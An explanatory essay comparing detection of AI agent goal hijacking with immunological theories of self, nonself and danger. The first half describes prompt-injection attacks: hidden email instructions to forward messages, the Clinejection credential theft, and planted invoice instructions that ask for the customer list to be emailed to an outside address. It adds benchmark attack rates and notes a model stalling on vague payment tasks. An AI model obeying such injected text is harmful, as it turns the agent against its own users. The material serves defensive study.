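# Detecting the hijacking of AI agents: by the origin of inputs or by behaviour

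## How an AI agent is hijacked and what a detector can examine

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as programs that send email, run code or make payments. Goal hijacking means making an agent pursue an attacker's aim instead of its user's. Attackers usually do this by prompt injection, which means placing text in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model acts on it as an instruction. A defender can look at where the text came from or at what the agent does after reading it. Immunologists have long argued over a similar question, whether the body responds to what is foreign or to signs of damage, and starting in 1994 computer scientists built intrusion detectors based on both ideas.

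### The loop and the single stream of text

Most definitions of "agent" describe a loop. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, break it into five steps. The system receives a goal from a person, divides it into smaller tasks, acts by calling tools, observes the results and revises its plan, and repeats the cycle until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. They add that a human checks in far less often than the agent acts, so an error at one step can affect many later ones before anyone notices.

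The language model in this loop only takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input from the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the user's request and the results of every tool call so far. If the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. After a dozen rounds, the input may contain one sentence from the user and thousands of words that other people wrote.

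An AI agent can be hijacked because its language model works directly on text and, as *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts it, lacks "a formal way to distinguish instructions from data". With a database, a programmer can send the command through one channel and a customer's name through another, so that nothing in the name can become a command. A language model has no second channel. Developers mark which text came from whom and train models to give those marks weight, but this learned behaviour can fail. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure "instruction boundary collapse".

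Telling the model to ignore instructions in documents helps only as far as the model complies. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tested this rule on two models with downloadable weights. With the rule in place, attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Google's Gemma-4 and 26% against OpenAI's gpt-oss, which largely ignored the rule.

### Prompt injection and goal hijacking

Prompt injection is direct when the user types the overriding text, typically to get round the developer's rules, and indirect when a third party puts it in material that a tool retrieves. Indirect injection turns an agent against its own user, and it has been harder to stop. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests of August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks are also easy to repeat. Anthropic's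 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an email with hidden text that orders an agent to forward internal messages; an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that obeys it.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) traces prompt injection to 2022 writings by Simon Willison, Riley Goodside, and Perez and Ribeiro, and its name to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a database command in a form field. The term "goal hijacking" was in use by 2024, when Debenedetti and colleagues applied the term to simple tests on models without tools. "Agent Goal Hijack" is the first entry in the first list of risks for agents from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published on 9 December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos,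 Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) illustrates the entry with EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made AI assistants leak data silently. Besides injected instructions, the entry covers deceptive tool outputs, forged messages between agents and poisoned data, according to a summary by LatticeFlow, a company that assesses AI systems.

Cline, which makes a popular coding agent, used a second agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the problem reports that anyone can file on its public code page. On 9 February 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that an outsider could turn this sorting agent against the company, and eight days later an unknown actor exploited the flaw, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The intruder obtained Cline's publishing credentials, reportedly with the help of prompt injection, and released an unauthorised version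 of Cline's software that installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, without users' consent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a figure of about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. Cline revoked the stolen credential the same day, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. The company called OpenClaw non-malicious and found no evidence of exposed user data.

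The sorting agent's whole job was to read text from strangers, so having a stranger as its author did not distinguish the harmful report from the legitimate ones. Planted text also does not always come from criminals. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud said in December 2026 it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions, a practice it had adopted to counter abuse of its services.

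### One run, and where a detector can look

Suppose a user at a small company tells an agent to pay this month's supplier invoices and file them. The agent can read the company's mailbox and shared folder, make bank payments, send email, and move or delete files. It therefore combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Some practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta", according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

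The model's first output is a call to search the mailbox, and the harness returns twelve invoices. A detector can already examine the source of each text, because the harness records which words came from the user and which came from an outside sender's attachment. It can check this record, called the text's provenance, without understanding the text. But the record is easy to lose. If the model condenses the twelve invoices into one note, the note has twelve sources, and a system that does not track them will treat the note as the agent's own work.

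A detector can also inspect the text itself at that point. For example, a second model can scan an invoice for anything that looks like an order to the agent before the agent acts on it. Anthropic runs checks like this on tool results in many of its products.

As the model processes the invoices, it computes long lists of numbers, called its internal state, which can also carry traces of an attack. *The Agent Knew* used a readout of that state to stop unauthorised actions by gpt-oss. This reduced the attack success rate from 28.5% to 17.5%, and the agent still completed almost as many of its users' tasks as before. The method requires access to the model's internal state, so a company that rents its model over the internet cannot use it.

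The detector can next examine the proposed action, a call to the payment tool with an amount and an account number. The harness can hold the call while the detector compares it with the user's request or a list of forbidden actions. Because the call hasn't run yet, refusing it causes a delay at most. Anthropic's coding agent checks actions at this point as well as scanning incoming text.

The last thing a detector can examine is the effect of the agent's action, such as a completed transfer of money or a sent email. The effect is the firmest evidence because nobody has to guess what the agent was about to do, but it is available only after the action is complete. A user can restore a file from a backup, but can't take back a customer list that was emailed to a stranger.

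### Six versions of the invoice task

What a detector ought to do depends on what the agent finds when it opens the files.

- Case A: an ordinary invoice from a known supplier.
- Case B: an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to email the company's customer list to an outside address.
- Case C: an invoice with a fraudster's bank account in place of the supplier's, and no instruction of any kind.
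- Case D: the instruction from case B, but in a document in the company's own shared folder, where the attacker planted it through a colleague's stolen account.
- Case E: an invoice on which the supplier asks for the payment reference in a certain format, a harmless request of the sort the user has told the agent to follow.
- Case F: no planted text at all. The user, by mistake, orders the agent to delete the archive of past invoices.

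Cases B, C and D involve an attacker. Case B is a textbook injection. In case C, a scan for hidden instructions finds nothing because the agent is paying an invoice, as its user asked, but one number is false and the attacker profits. Case D has the same wording as B but comes from a reputable address. Cases A and E are innocent, although E contains the kind of outside instructions that a scan looks for. In case F, nobody has hijacked the agent, but the company could still lose its records. Sorting the six cases by origin, by departure from the task or by harm gives different groupings.

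The request to "pay the invoices" is also risky because it is vague. The agent has to take every amount and account number from documents that outsiders wrote. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, grouped users' tasks by how much they leave to the agent. On banking tasks with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user delegated most and 13.9% when the user specified everything.

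### Counting the errors

A missed attack is a hijacking (case B, C or D) that the detector does not flag. A false alarm is a flag on a harmless case, such as A or E, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. Case F belongs in neither count, because a system that stops the deletion helps the user but has not detected a hijacking.

A more sensitive detector catches more attacks but also interrupts more harmless work. *The Agent Knew* reports how many hijacked tool calls its detector catches when the detector is set to flag 10% of harmless calls. That rate is high, since an agent that needed thirty calls to pay and file the invoices would set off about three false alarms in a month with no attack.

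Two further measures describe the agent and its defences together. The attack success rate is the share of attempted hijackings in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Task completion is the share of users' tasks that the agent finishes correctly. An attack that the detector misses may still fail, since the model may read the hidden order in case B and carry on paying invoices. An agent with a low attack success rate can still be useless. When *AutoDojo* put a filter called PIGuard in front of DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent Chinese model, the benchmark's standard attack never succeeded, but task completion without any attack dropped from 89.5% to 54.4%.

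### AgentDojo and the current scores

Much of the research on agent defences takes both measures from AgentDojo, for which Debenedetti and colleagues built four mock applications: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each application has tools that work on stored data, and testers can insert attacks at set places in that data. The first version had 97 user tasks. In the bank, for example, one user task is to pay a bill from a file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same application gave 629 test cases. The version that *SecOPD* (2026) used has 949 because the workspace has gained more attacker goals.

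After each run, one short program checks the agent's output and the state of the mock application to see whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed programs over a language model as judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge as well. They report task completion without an attack, task completion under attack, and attack success rate.

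The definitions of task completion and attack success have changed since. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task as completed under attack only if the attack had no side effects. *SecOPD* scores task completion and attack success separately, so if an agent pays both the supplier and the thief, the task counts as completed and the attack counts as successful. *Render Before Reading* (2026) adds a looser measure of attack success that also counts failed attempts at the harmful action.

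In 2024 the best models completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases. DeepSeek-v4-Pro now completes 89.5% of tasks, and the standard attack succeeds against it less than 10% of the time, even with no defence. Progress is uneven. In *The Agent Knew*, attacks on gpt-oss succeeded in 28.5% of cases overall and 64% of the banking cases. In the *Render Before Reading* trials, no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt. However, the model also often put off payments when the request left details open, so its safety was partly due to inaction, and the experimenters switched to a prompt that told it to carry out the task.

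These figures come mostly from attacks fixed in advance, which soon become outdated. *AutoDojo*'s generated attacks reached 8.2% against DeepSeek-v4-Pro, and 13.2% in banking, both higher than the standard attack achieved on the undefended model. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn, another successor, includes helpful instructions from third parties. It therefore covers case E and penalises any defence that ignores all third-party instructions.

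The security company Gray Swan collects attacks from public competitions and updates its test set as the attacks improve. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first scored 2.0% on it, the share of cases in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded. The same model scored 4.8% on the September 2026 version, which has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 had the lowest score, 1.0%. The best model from another developer scored 9.2%, and most scored between 24% and 53%.

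Anthropic also published results against an adaptive attacker, which refines its attacks by testing them on the target system. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87% of attempts succeeded. When Anthropic switched on its scan of incoming text, the rate fell to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers the set-up far more permissive than real conditions, because a real attacker cannot practise on the target. Every successful attack came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which a separate safety filter had redirected about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Against Opus 5 without the scan, 90.93% of attempts succeeded, and some of those successes were against Opus 5 itself.

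## Self, nonself and danger: what triggers an immune response

The immune system attacks bacteria and viruses and mostly leaves the body's own tissue alone. From the 1950s most immunologists explained this by origin, saying that the body tolerates its own constituents (self) and attacks everything foreign (nonself). In 1994 Polly Matzinger proposed that damage triggers an immune response, regardless of where the cause of the damage came from. Computer scientists later borrowed both ideas to detect intruders in computers.

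The dispute concerns a few kinds of cell. Lymphocytes are white blood cells that each carry receptors of a single shape. An antigen is a molecule that some lymphocyte's receptor can bind. Lymphocytes include B cells, which make antibodies, and T cells. CD8 T cells kill infected cells, and CD4 T cells, or helper cells, send signals that most B cells and CD8 cells need to keep up a response. A T cell's receptor binds only to fragments of antigen on the surface of another cell. Antigen-presenting cells specialise in displaying these fragments, and dendritic cells are the most potent of them.

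### Burnet: the body removes the cells that would attack it

In the early 1900s Paul Ehrlich injected a goat with another goat's red blood cells. The injected goat made antibodies against the other goat's cells but not against its own. Ehrlich realised that antibodies against its own blood would have been devastating, and he assumed that something must prevent them (Bretscher 2022, *An integrated view of immunological tolerance*).

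Frank Macfarlane Burnet and Frank Fenner proposed in the late 1940s that antigens present early in development destroy the body's ability to respond to them later. Peter Medawar, Milan Hašek and their colleagues then exposed animal fetuses to a foreign antigen and found that the animals could not respond to it as young adults, so their immune systems in effect treated it as self.

Burnet proposed a mechanism in the late 1950s, the theory of clonal selection. Each lymphocyte has its own receptor. When a lymphocyte meets an antigen that fits its receptor, it multiplies into a clone of identical cells, which carry out the immune response. The body deletes or disables any lymphocyte whose receptor fits one of the body's own molecules. The theory explained why immune responses are specific, why the body remembers an infection and why it tolerates itself. *Self or nonself* (Duhamel and Salzet,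 2025) describes how the theory dominated textbooks and transplant medicine for decades.

Joshua Lederberg pointed out in 1959 that the deletion can never stop, because the body makes new lymphocytes throughout life. He proposed that each new lymphocyte goes through a short immature stage. If it meets its antigen during that stage, it is deleted; otherwise, after a few days, it matures into a cell that responds to the antigen. Later research largely confirmed this for B cells and T cells. T cells mature in the thymus, an organ in the chest, and immunologists call the deletion of self-reactive cells there negative selection.

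Negative selection misses some self-reactive T cells. The thymus contains many of the body's molecules, but too little of some, such as insulin, to remove every T cell that fits them. The remaining cells mature and reach the rest of the body, yet most people don't develop diabetes from an attack on their insulin. Much of the later argument is about what restrains these cells.

### Bretscher and Cohn: two signals

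In 1970, Peter Bretscher and Melvin Cohn proposed that a lymphocyte needs two signals to become active. It receives the first, which they called signal 1, when an antigen binds to its receptor. Signal 1 alone inactivates the cell if it lasts for a few days. Signal 2 comes from a second lymphocyte, a helper, that has bound the same antigen.

This requirement separates self from nonself by timing. Insulin, for example, is present before the body has made any lymphocytes. The first mature lymphocyte that fits insulin has no other lymphocyte to help it, so insulin inactivates it, and the same happens to each one that follows. But lymphocytes that fit a foreign antigen accumulate while the antigen is absent, so when it arrives there are enough of them to help one another.

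The model also explained puzzling experiments on rabbits by the immunologist Weigle in the early 1960s. Newborn rabbits given a large dose of albumin from cow's blood did not make antibodies to it when they received it again at three months. But when Weigle gave them human albumin, which slightly resembles the cow protein, they made antibodies, and some of these also bound the cow protein. The rabbits must have had B cells that could attack cow albumin all along. On Bretscher and Cohn's account, those B cells lacked helpers until the human protein brought in helpers that recognised it. Infection with group A streptococci can cause rheumatic heart disease in the same way, because the bacteria resemble heart tissue closely enough to activate lymphocytes that recognise both.

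The meaning of "two signals" later changed. In the 1970s Kevin Lafferty and Alastair Cunningham found that T cells need a second signal from the cell that displays the antigen, and other researchers traced this signal to B7 molecules on antigen-presenting cells. Immunologists call it costimulation and often credit Bretscher and Cohn with predicting it. Bretscher (2014) rejects that credit in *The Activation and Inactivation of Mature CD4 T cells*. In the 1970 model, signal 2 comes only from a cell that has itself bound the antigen, so the signal carries information about that antigen, whereas an antigen-presenting cell can costimulate T cells of any kind. If costimulation determines whether a response begins, something else must determine when antigen-presenting cells provide it.

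### Janeway: microbial patterns

Charles Janeway based his 1989 answer on what he called the "immunologists' dirty little secret": many purified foreign proteins provoke no immune response in laboratory animals unless the experimenter mixes them with an adjuvant, an additive that usually contains bacterial material. The need for an adjuvant shows that foreignness alone is not enough to trigger a response.

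Janeway proposed that antigen-presenting cells carry inherited receptors for molecular patterns common among microbes but absent from the host. One such pattern is lipopolysaccharide, a component of the outer membrane of many bacteria. When a receptor binds one of these patterns, the cell begins to costimulate T cells. The trigger is therefore "infectious nonself" rather than everything foreign. In 1997 Janeway and colleagues identified the first human Toll-like receptor, a receptor of the kind he had predicted, and the discovery led to a large field of research.

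Tournier and Quesnel-Hellmann (2006), in *Host–Pathogen Interactions*, list two questions that the theory left open. One is why the body treats harmless microbes differently from harmful ones, although both carry the same patterns. The other is why it rejects transplanted organs, which are sterile.

### Matzinger: danger

In Matzinger's danger theory, the body's own cells trigger an immune response when they are stressed or injured. They release alarm signals, which cause antigen-presenting cells to costimulate T cells. If a T cell meets its antigen when there are no alarm signals, the antigen inactivates it, which is how the theory explains why most T cells that recognise insulin are harmless. According to the theory, a pathogen provokes a response because it injures cells, not because it is foreign. The immune system can therefore respond to self that is dangerous and tolerate nonself that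 does no harm.

The way a cell dies affects whether it triggers an immune response. In apoptosis, the orderly death that is part of normal development and upkeep, the cell stays sealed while its neighbours clear it away. In necrosis, which follows injury, the cell membrane breaks and the contents spill out. Gallucci, Lolkema and Matzinger (1999), in *Natural adjuvants*, tested whether dendritic cells respond differently to the two kinds of death. They exposed mouse dendritic cells to other cells in various conditions, with no foreign substance present. Stressed cells, virus-infected cells and cells that had died by necrosis all activated the dendritic cells, while healthy cells and cells that had died by apoptosis did not. When they injected the activating substances into mice together with an antigen, the mice mounted an immune response to the antigen, which showed that material from damaged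 cells could serve as an adjuvant, as Janeway's bacterial material did.

The experiment showed that damage can activate dendritic cells without any microbe. Matzinger's much stronger claim is that every immune response depends on signals of damage. Testing it requires cases where foreign material is present without damage, or damage occurs without foreign material.

### Six cases and three predictions

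Matzinger set out those cases in 2002. *The danger theory* (Pradeu and Cooper, 2012), a review of the theory's first two decades, arranged them in a table, which is simplified below.

| What the body meets | Self/nonself theory (Burnet) | Infectious nonself theory (Janeway) | Danger theory (Matzinger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self, not dangerous | No response | No response | No response |
| Self, dangerous | No response | No response | Response |
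| Nonself, not dangerous, no microbial patterns | Response | No response | No response |
| Nonself, not dangerous, with microbial patterns | Response | Response | No response |
| Nonself, dangerous, no microbial patterns | Response | No response | Response |
| Nonself, dangerous, with microbial patterns | Response | Response | Response |

The theories agree about healthy tissue and harmful microbes, so these cases, though the most common, can't be used to choose between them. In each of the other four cases, one theory's prediction differs from the others'. Only Matzinger's predicts an immune response to the body's own tissue when it is injured, and only hers predicts that the body will leave harmless microbes alone, such as gut bacteria. Only Burnet's predicts that the body will attack harmless foreign tissue that carries no microbes, such as a fetus. Only Janeway's predicts that the body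 will ignore a sterile foreign object that does damage. Matzinger puts a newly transplanted organ in this last category, because the surgeon has injured the patient to insert it.

### Inflammation without infection

The danger theory works best for immune responses to the body's own injured tissue. In gout, and in lung diseases caused by inhaling asbestos or silica, people develop severe inflammation without infection. Pradeu and Cooper describe a cluster of proteins inside cells, the NLRP3 inflammasome, that non-microbial substances can switch on and that researchers have linked to these diseases. Injury can also trigger a response by lymphocytes. After a heart attack, people often have antibodies against their own tissue. Gallucci and Matzinger, in *Danger signals*, suggest that the injured heart muscle is the cause, since it produces a substance that activates dendritic cells. They add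 that these responses are usually transient but could contribute to lasting disease if the injury became chronic.

Burnet's theory treats such reactions as malfunctions. Janeway's has no place for them, since there are no microbial patterns present.

### The fetus and the bacteria in the gut

A fetus has antigens from its father that are foreign to its mother, but the mother's body normally doesn't reject it. Fetal cells also enter the mother's blood and can stay there; in 1996 Diana Bianchi and colleagues reported finding male cells in women as long as 27 years after they had given birth. These facts count against any simple version of Burnet's theory but fit Matzinger's, because a healthy fetus does no damage.

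But the absence of damage is only part of the explanation. Duhamel and Salzet describe specialised immune cells in the uterus, including regulatory T cells, that help fetal tissue survive. Regulatory T cells restrain other immune cells, but something has to activate them too. According to Pradeu and Cooper, the danger theory does not satisfactorily explain what activates them, since neither damage nor inflammation appears to be responsible.

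Gut bacteria raise a similar difficulty. They are foreign, they carry microbial patterns, and people live with trillions of them. The gut's immune system responds to them constantly, but in a tightly controlled way that maintains a balance. Some of the bacteria even help the body produce the regulatory T cells that restrain the response. This conflicts with Matzinger's explanation that gut bacteria provoke no response because they cause no damage. Some can also provoke a strong response just by moving to another part of the intestine, even if they have damaged nothing. The table lists only "response" and "no response", and neither describes the relationship between the gut and its bacteria.

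### Tumours

Matzinger originally held that the immune system does not respond to tumours and that only the danger theory could explain why. She argued that a tumour consists of healthy, growing cells that do not normally die by necrosis or send out alarm signals. Later research showed that the immune system does respond to tumours and eliminates many of them. Some cancer drugs now exploit this response by blocking PD-1 or CTLA-4, two molecules that hold T cells back. T cells already in the patient's body then attack the tumour. These drugs can also cause inflammation in healthy tissue.

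Defenders of the danger theory can reply that tumours do send out alarm signals. Fruit flies provide some support for this, since tumours and sterile wounds set off the same chain of signals in them and cause their blood cells to multiply. Pradeu and Cooper object, with good reason, that the theory once explained why the immune system doesn't respond to tumours and now explains equally well why it does. They think the immune system is more likely to respond to molecular changes in tumour cells than to damage. If so, it responds because the tumour has become slightly foreign, which is closer to Burnet's view than to Matzinger's.

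### Grafts

Transplants are sterile, so Janeway's theory doesn't predict that the body will reject them. Matzinger could say that surgery injures the patient and the injury triggers the immune response, and this was supposed to be one of the danger theory's successes. Pradeu and Cooper object that the body does not reject autografts, such as skin moved from one part of a patient's body to another, even though they involve the same sort of cutting.

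A defender of the danger theory can reply that, under the theory, self-reactive T cells usually meet their antigens when there is no alarm and become inactive, so by the time of the operation few T cells are left that could attack the patient's own skin. This reply is coherent, but because the injury is the same in both grafts, it attributes their different fates to which lymphocytes have survived, which is Burnet's explanation of rejection.

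Bingaman, Ha and colleagues (2000), in *Vigorous allograft rejection in the absence of danger*, tested whether mice would reject grafts after the effects of surgery had passed. They transplanted skin or hearts from other mice into mice that lacked a gene called Rag1 and therefore had no working lymphocytes to reject the grafts. They supplied T cells only after the grafts had healed and showed no sign of inflammation. Some mice received an injection of T cells. Others received a bone graft from mice without a thymus, so that they could build up T cells of their own at a natural rate. Both groups vigorously rejected the old, healed grafts.

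The mice with the bone grafts are the more telling case, because their T cells developed in a body where the foreign tissue was already in place and giving no sign of danger. According to the danger theory, the graft should have inactivated them. The result is also hard to reconcile with Bretscher and Cohn's model, which predicts that an antigen will inactivate matching lymphocytes as they appear, a few at a time. But Bretscher's later work suggests that this mechanism works only when the thymus has already removed most of the self-reactive cells, because otherwise they emerge too quickly and begin to help one another. Bingaman and colleagues similarly concluded that without deletion in the thymus, the body's other restraints are too weak to protect a graft, even in the absence of danger.

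So rejection does not seem to require danger signals. In *Non-self recognition by monocytes initiates allograft rejection*, Oberbarnscheidt and colleagues (2014) found that signals from dying cells in the graft were also not enough to start it. Rejection began when monocytes, which are white blood cells but not lymphocytes, recognised the graft as foreign. Monocytes belong to the fast, inborn part of immunity that Janeway had thought specialised in microbes.

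Rejection also happens in nature, without surgical injury. Colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri*, a small marine animal, may reject each other when they grow into contact. Burnet's theory has trouble explaining pregnancy, but it gives by far the best explanation of graft rejection.

### Damage as cause and as effect

Even when damage and an immune response occur together, the damage may have come second, because immune cells injure tissue when they fight an infection. Pradeu and Cooper observe that if every response caused damage and all damage caused a response, the first infection would start an endless cycle. Some microbial patterns also provoke a response when there is no damage. The earliest inflammatory signals in an infection usually come from macrophages, cells that swallow microbes, and something must have activated them before the damage occurred.

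The 2013 review *The Dendritic Cell Response to Classic, Emerging, and Homeostatic Danger Signals* distinguishes primary from secondary danger signals. Primary signals are molecules that are normally hidden inside cells, where they mostly have other functions, and that escape when tissue is damaged. Secondary signals are molecules that immune cells secrete once they are already active, so they sustain and steer a response, but only primary signals can explain how one begins without infection.

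Pathogens provide some indirect evidence about which signals matter, because natural selection favours those that suppress whatever would expose them. Tournier and Quesnel-Hellmann collected examples of pathogens suppressing both kinds of signal, microbial patterns and damage. The vaccinia virus makes several proteins that block the pathways leading from the Toll-like receptors, which stops the cell reacting to microbial patterns. Other microbes, including the bacteria that cause plague and anthrax, can make immune cells die by apoptosis, which doesn't spill the cells' contents and leaves remains that dampen the response of neighbouring immune cells. If either signal were irrelevant to the immune response, it would be hard to explain why so many pathogens had evolved ways to suppress it.

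### Is "danger" circular?

Matzinger and her colleagues have written of danger, damage, stress, injury, necrosis and inappropriate cell death as if these were one thing, but they are different. A cell can die by necrosis without harming the tissue around it, and a transplanted kidney is dangerous only in an odd sense, since the patient needs it to live. Allergies are the worst case for the danger theory, because some people's immune systems react violently to pollen and peanuts, which are harmless in themselves. It is circular to explain this by saying that the immune system wrongly treats them as dangerous, because the only evidence that it does so is the reaction itself.

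To solve this problem, Pradeu and Cooper suggest replacing the word "danger" with "damage" and renaming the theory accordingly. An observer can establish whether a cell has burst or a tissue has torn without first checking for an immune response, so evidence could disprove the claim that damage triggers immunity. Matzinger had moved in the same direction, and most of the experimental work concerns damage.

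The damage theory then needs a list of molecules that carry the signal, and a rule for deciding what belongs on the list. Hajime Kono and Kenneth Rock proposed four criteria in 2008:

1. The molecule is active when highly purified.
2. Its activity does not come from contamination with microbial molecules, such as lipopolysaccharide.
3. It is active at the concentrations that actually occur in diseased or injured tissue.
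4. Removing or inactivating it reduces the effect of dead cells on the immune system, ideally both in the laboratory dish and in the living animal.

Few candidates meet all four, as Kono and Rock admit. Heat-shock proteins, which cells produce in larger amounts under stress, were for a time the textbook example of a damage signal. Several groups then suggested that traces of bacterial lipopolysaccharide in the samples might have caused the effect. If so, the experiments had demonstrated Janeway's mechanism instead of Matzinger's. Other work suggested that some heat-shock proteins reduce inflammation. In 2011 the immunologists Chen and Nuñez, replying to critics of the idea that heat-shock proteins are damage signals, admitted that the evidence for it was "weak at best".

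The evidence for uric acid is stronger. Injured cells release it, and it causes dendritic cells to mature. Mice that receive it together with an antigen produce a stronger CD8 response. When researchers eliminated uric acid from mice, their killer T cells responded less to an antigen on transplanted cells, which is the kind of evidence the fourth criterion requires. Some response remained, however, so uric acid cannot be the only signal involved.

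The charge of circularity doesn't hold for any molecule that meets the criteria, but the criteria don't help with the broader claim that every immune response begins with damage. No experiment can refute that claim as long as a defender can explain a case like Bingaman's healed grafts by supposing a damage signal that nobody has yet detected.

### Guards in plants

Plants have no lymphocytes or antibodies, and some of their defences respond to specific proteins rather than to foreignness or general damage. Many plant pathogens inject proteins into the plant's cells to disable its defences. Some of the resistance proteins inside those cells bind directly to a particular pathogen protein. Others bind to one of the plant's own proteins and react when something alters it. The guard hypothesis describes this second kind, in which the resistance protein is the guard and the plant protein it monitors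 is the "guardee".

The best-known example comes from thale cress, a small weed widely used in plant research. One of its proteins, RIN4, helps to regulate the plant's defences, and several proteins from the bacterium *Pseudomonas syringae* interfere with it. One of these cuts RIN4 apart. A guard called RPS2 is inactive as long as RIN4 is intact. When RIN4 disappears, RPS2 sets off a strong defence in which the infected cell often dies and the infection stops. A second guard, RPM1, reacts when other bacterial proteins chemically alter RIN4.

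Because a guard doesn't have to bind the pathogen's protein, one guard can cover several pathogens that attack the same target, including some that the plant's ancestors never encountered. It can also react before the tissue is damaged, because it responds to the tampering that makes damage possible. However, a pathogen that leaves the guarded proteins alone will not set off the guard. Pradeu and Cooper briefly mention plants among the organisms whose inborn defences may respond to harm done to the host. The guard mechanism supports a restricted form of that idea, in which the harm is a specific change to a specific protein.

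### Bretscher's defence of self and nonself

Bretscher accepts that microbial patterns and damage affect the immune response. He thinks it makes sense for alarm signals to control its speed and strength. But he denies that they determine whether a CD4 T cell becomes active or inactive, because an alarm signal carries no information about which antigen caused it.

He asks the reader to imagine two T cells that have just left the thymus. One fits an antigen from a virus, and the other fits one of the body's own molecules, such as insulin. Both antigens are present, and the virus is causing damage. In both Janeway's theory and Matzinger's, the alarm activates antigen-presenting cells, which display fragments of whatever they have taken up, foreign or not. They could therefore activate both T cells. Since the body is nearly always responding to something, self-reactive T cells would constantly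 have chances to become active, and autoimmune disease should be much more common than it is. Bretscher concludes that any acceptable theory must satisfy a "principle of non-interference": a response to a foreign antigen must not disturb the process that inactivates T cells against self.

Supporters of the danger theory reply that alarms are temporary. An infection may activate a few self-reactive T cells, but once it has cleared, those cells meet their antigen without an alarm and become inactive again. Experiments have shown that activated CD4 cells can become inactive in this way. Neither side has settled whether this happens often enough to keep people healthy.

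Bretscher also offers experiments from his laboratory. One used hen egg lysozyme, a protein from egg white, in a strain of mice in which about half of the CD4 T cells that respond to the protein fit a single fragment of it. The team eliminated these cells in some mice by injecting high doses of that fragment, then gave treated and untreated mice the same lysozyme, free of lipopolysaccharide. As expected, the treated mice produced no T cells against that fragment, but they also produced far fewer against the protein's other fragments. Both groups had received the same lysozyme injection and presumably the same alarm signals, so the difference must lie in how many T cells were available to help one another. In another experiment, T cells against one molecule helped T cells against another only if the two molecules were joined. Limiting help to T cells that respond to parts of the same object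 would satisfy the principle of non-interference.

The lysozyme experiment is good evidence that T cells cooperate and that an alarm is not sufficient. Bretscher thinks it also shows, convincingly and in general, that CD4 T cells need neither microbial patterns nor danger signals to become active, but the result doesn't establish this, because the untreated mice, which did respond, may have had an alarm to help them. His other example bears on the point more directly, since mice respond to sheep red blood cells injected through a sharp needle with no adjuvant. Colin Anderson and Matzinger objected that mice already have some antibodies to sheep cells, which could coat the injected cells and activate dendritic cells. Bretscher answered that rat red blood cells also provoke a response, and that a very sensitive test found no cells making antibodies against them in untreated mice.

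Since 1999 Bretscher has defended a revised model in which activation takes two steps. A dendritic cell first causes a T cell to multiply, with the help of costimulation. The resulting T cells must then meet a B cell that recognises the same antigen and that another helper T cell has already activated. If they don't, they die or become unresponsive. The model's weakness is that three rare cells have to find one another, which he calls the scarcity problem. He points out that the T cells have multiplied by then, and that researchers have filmed them moving to the part of the lymph node where B cells gather. By his own account, most immunologists still prefer models in which microbial patterns or danger determine whether T cells are activated.

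### Change as a trigger

Grossman (2019), in *Immunological Paradigms, Mechanisms, and Models*, describes another possibility, which he and William Paul first proposed in the early 1990s. In their view, lymphocytes respond to sudden change. Each cell adjusts its threshold to the level of stimulation it usually receives, including constant weak stimulation from the body's own molecules. The threshold rises along with a slow increase in stimulation, so the cell becomes active only when stimulation increases faster than the threshold can adjust.

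This would explain why the body tolerates its own tissue, resident bacteria and some chronic infections, since all of them are always there. It would also explain why animals can reject a large number of transplanted foreign tumour cells, even without visible inflammation, while a small number may "sneak through" and grow into a tumour that the animal never rejects. The two doses do not differ in foreignness or microbial patterns. The corresponding weakness is that a threat which grows slowly enough becomes part of the normal background.

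### The present view

Duhamel and Salzet argue that the distinction between self and nonself can't fully explain immune responses, though it still explains some of them. The body tolerates many foreign things, including fetal cells and gut bacteria, and the immune system mounts no strong attack on the large amount of ancient viral material in human DNA. The same antigen can provoke a response in one setting and none in another, depending on tissue damage, resident microbes, earlier infections and the person's age. Most immunologists now accept that this context matters, and damage signals are an established part of it, alongside other influences.

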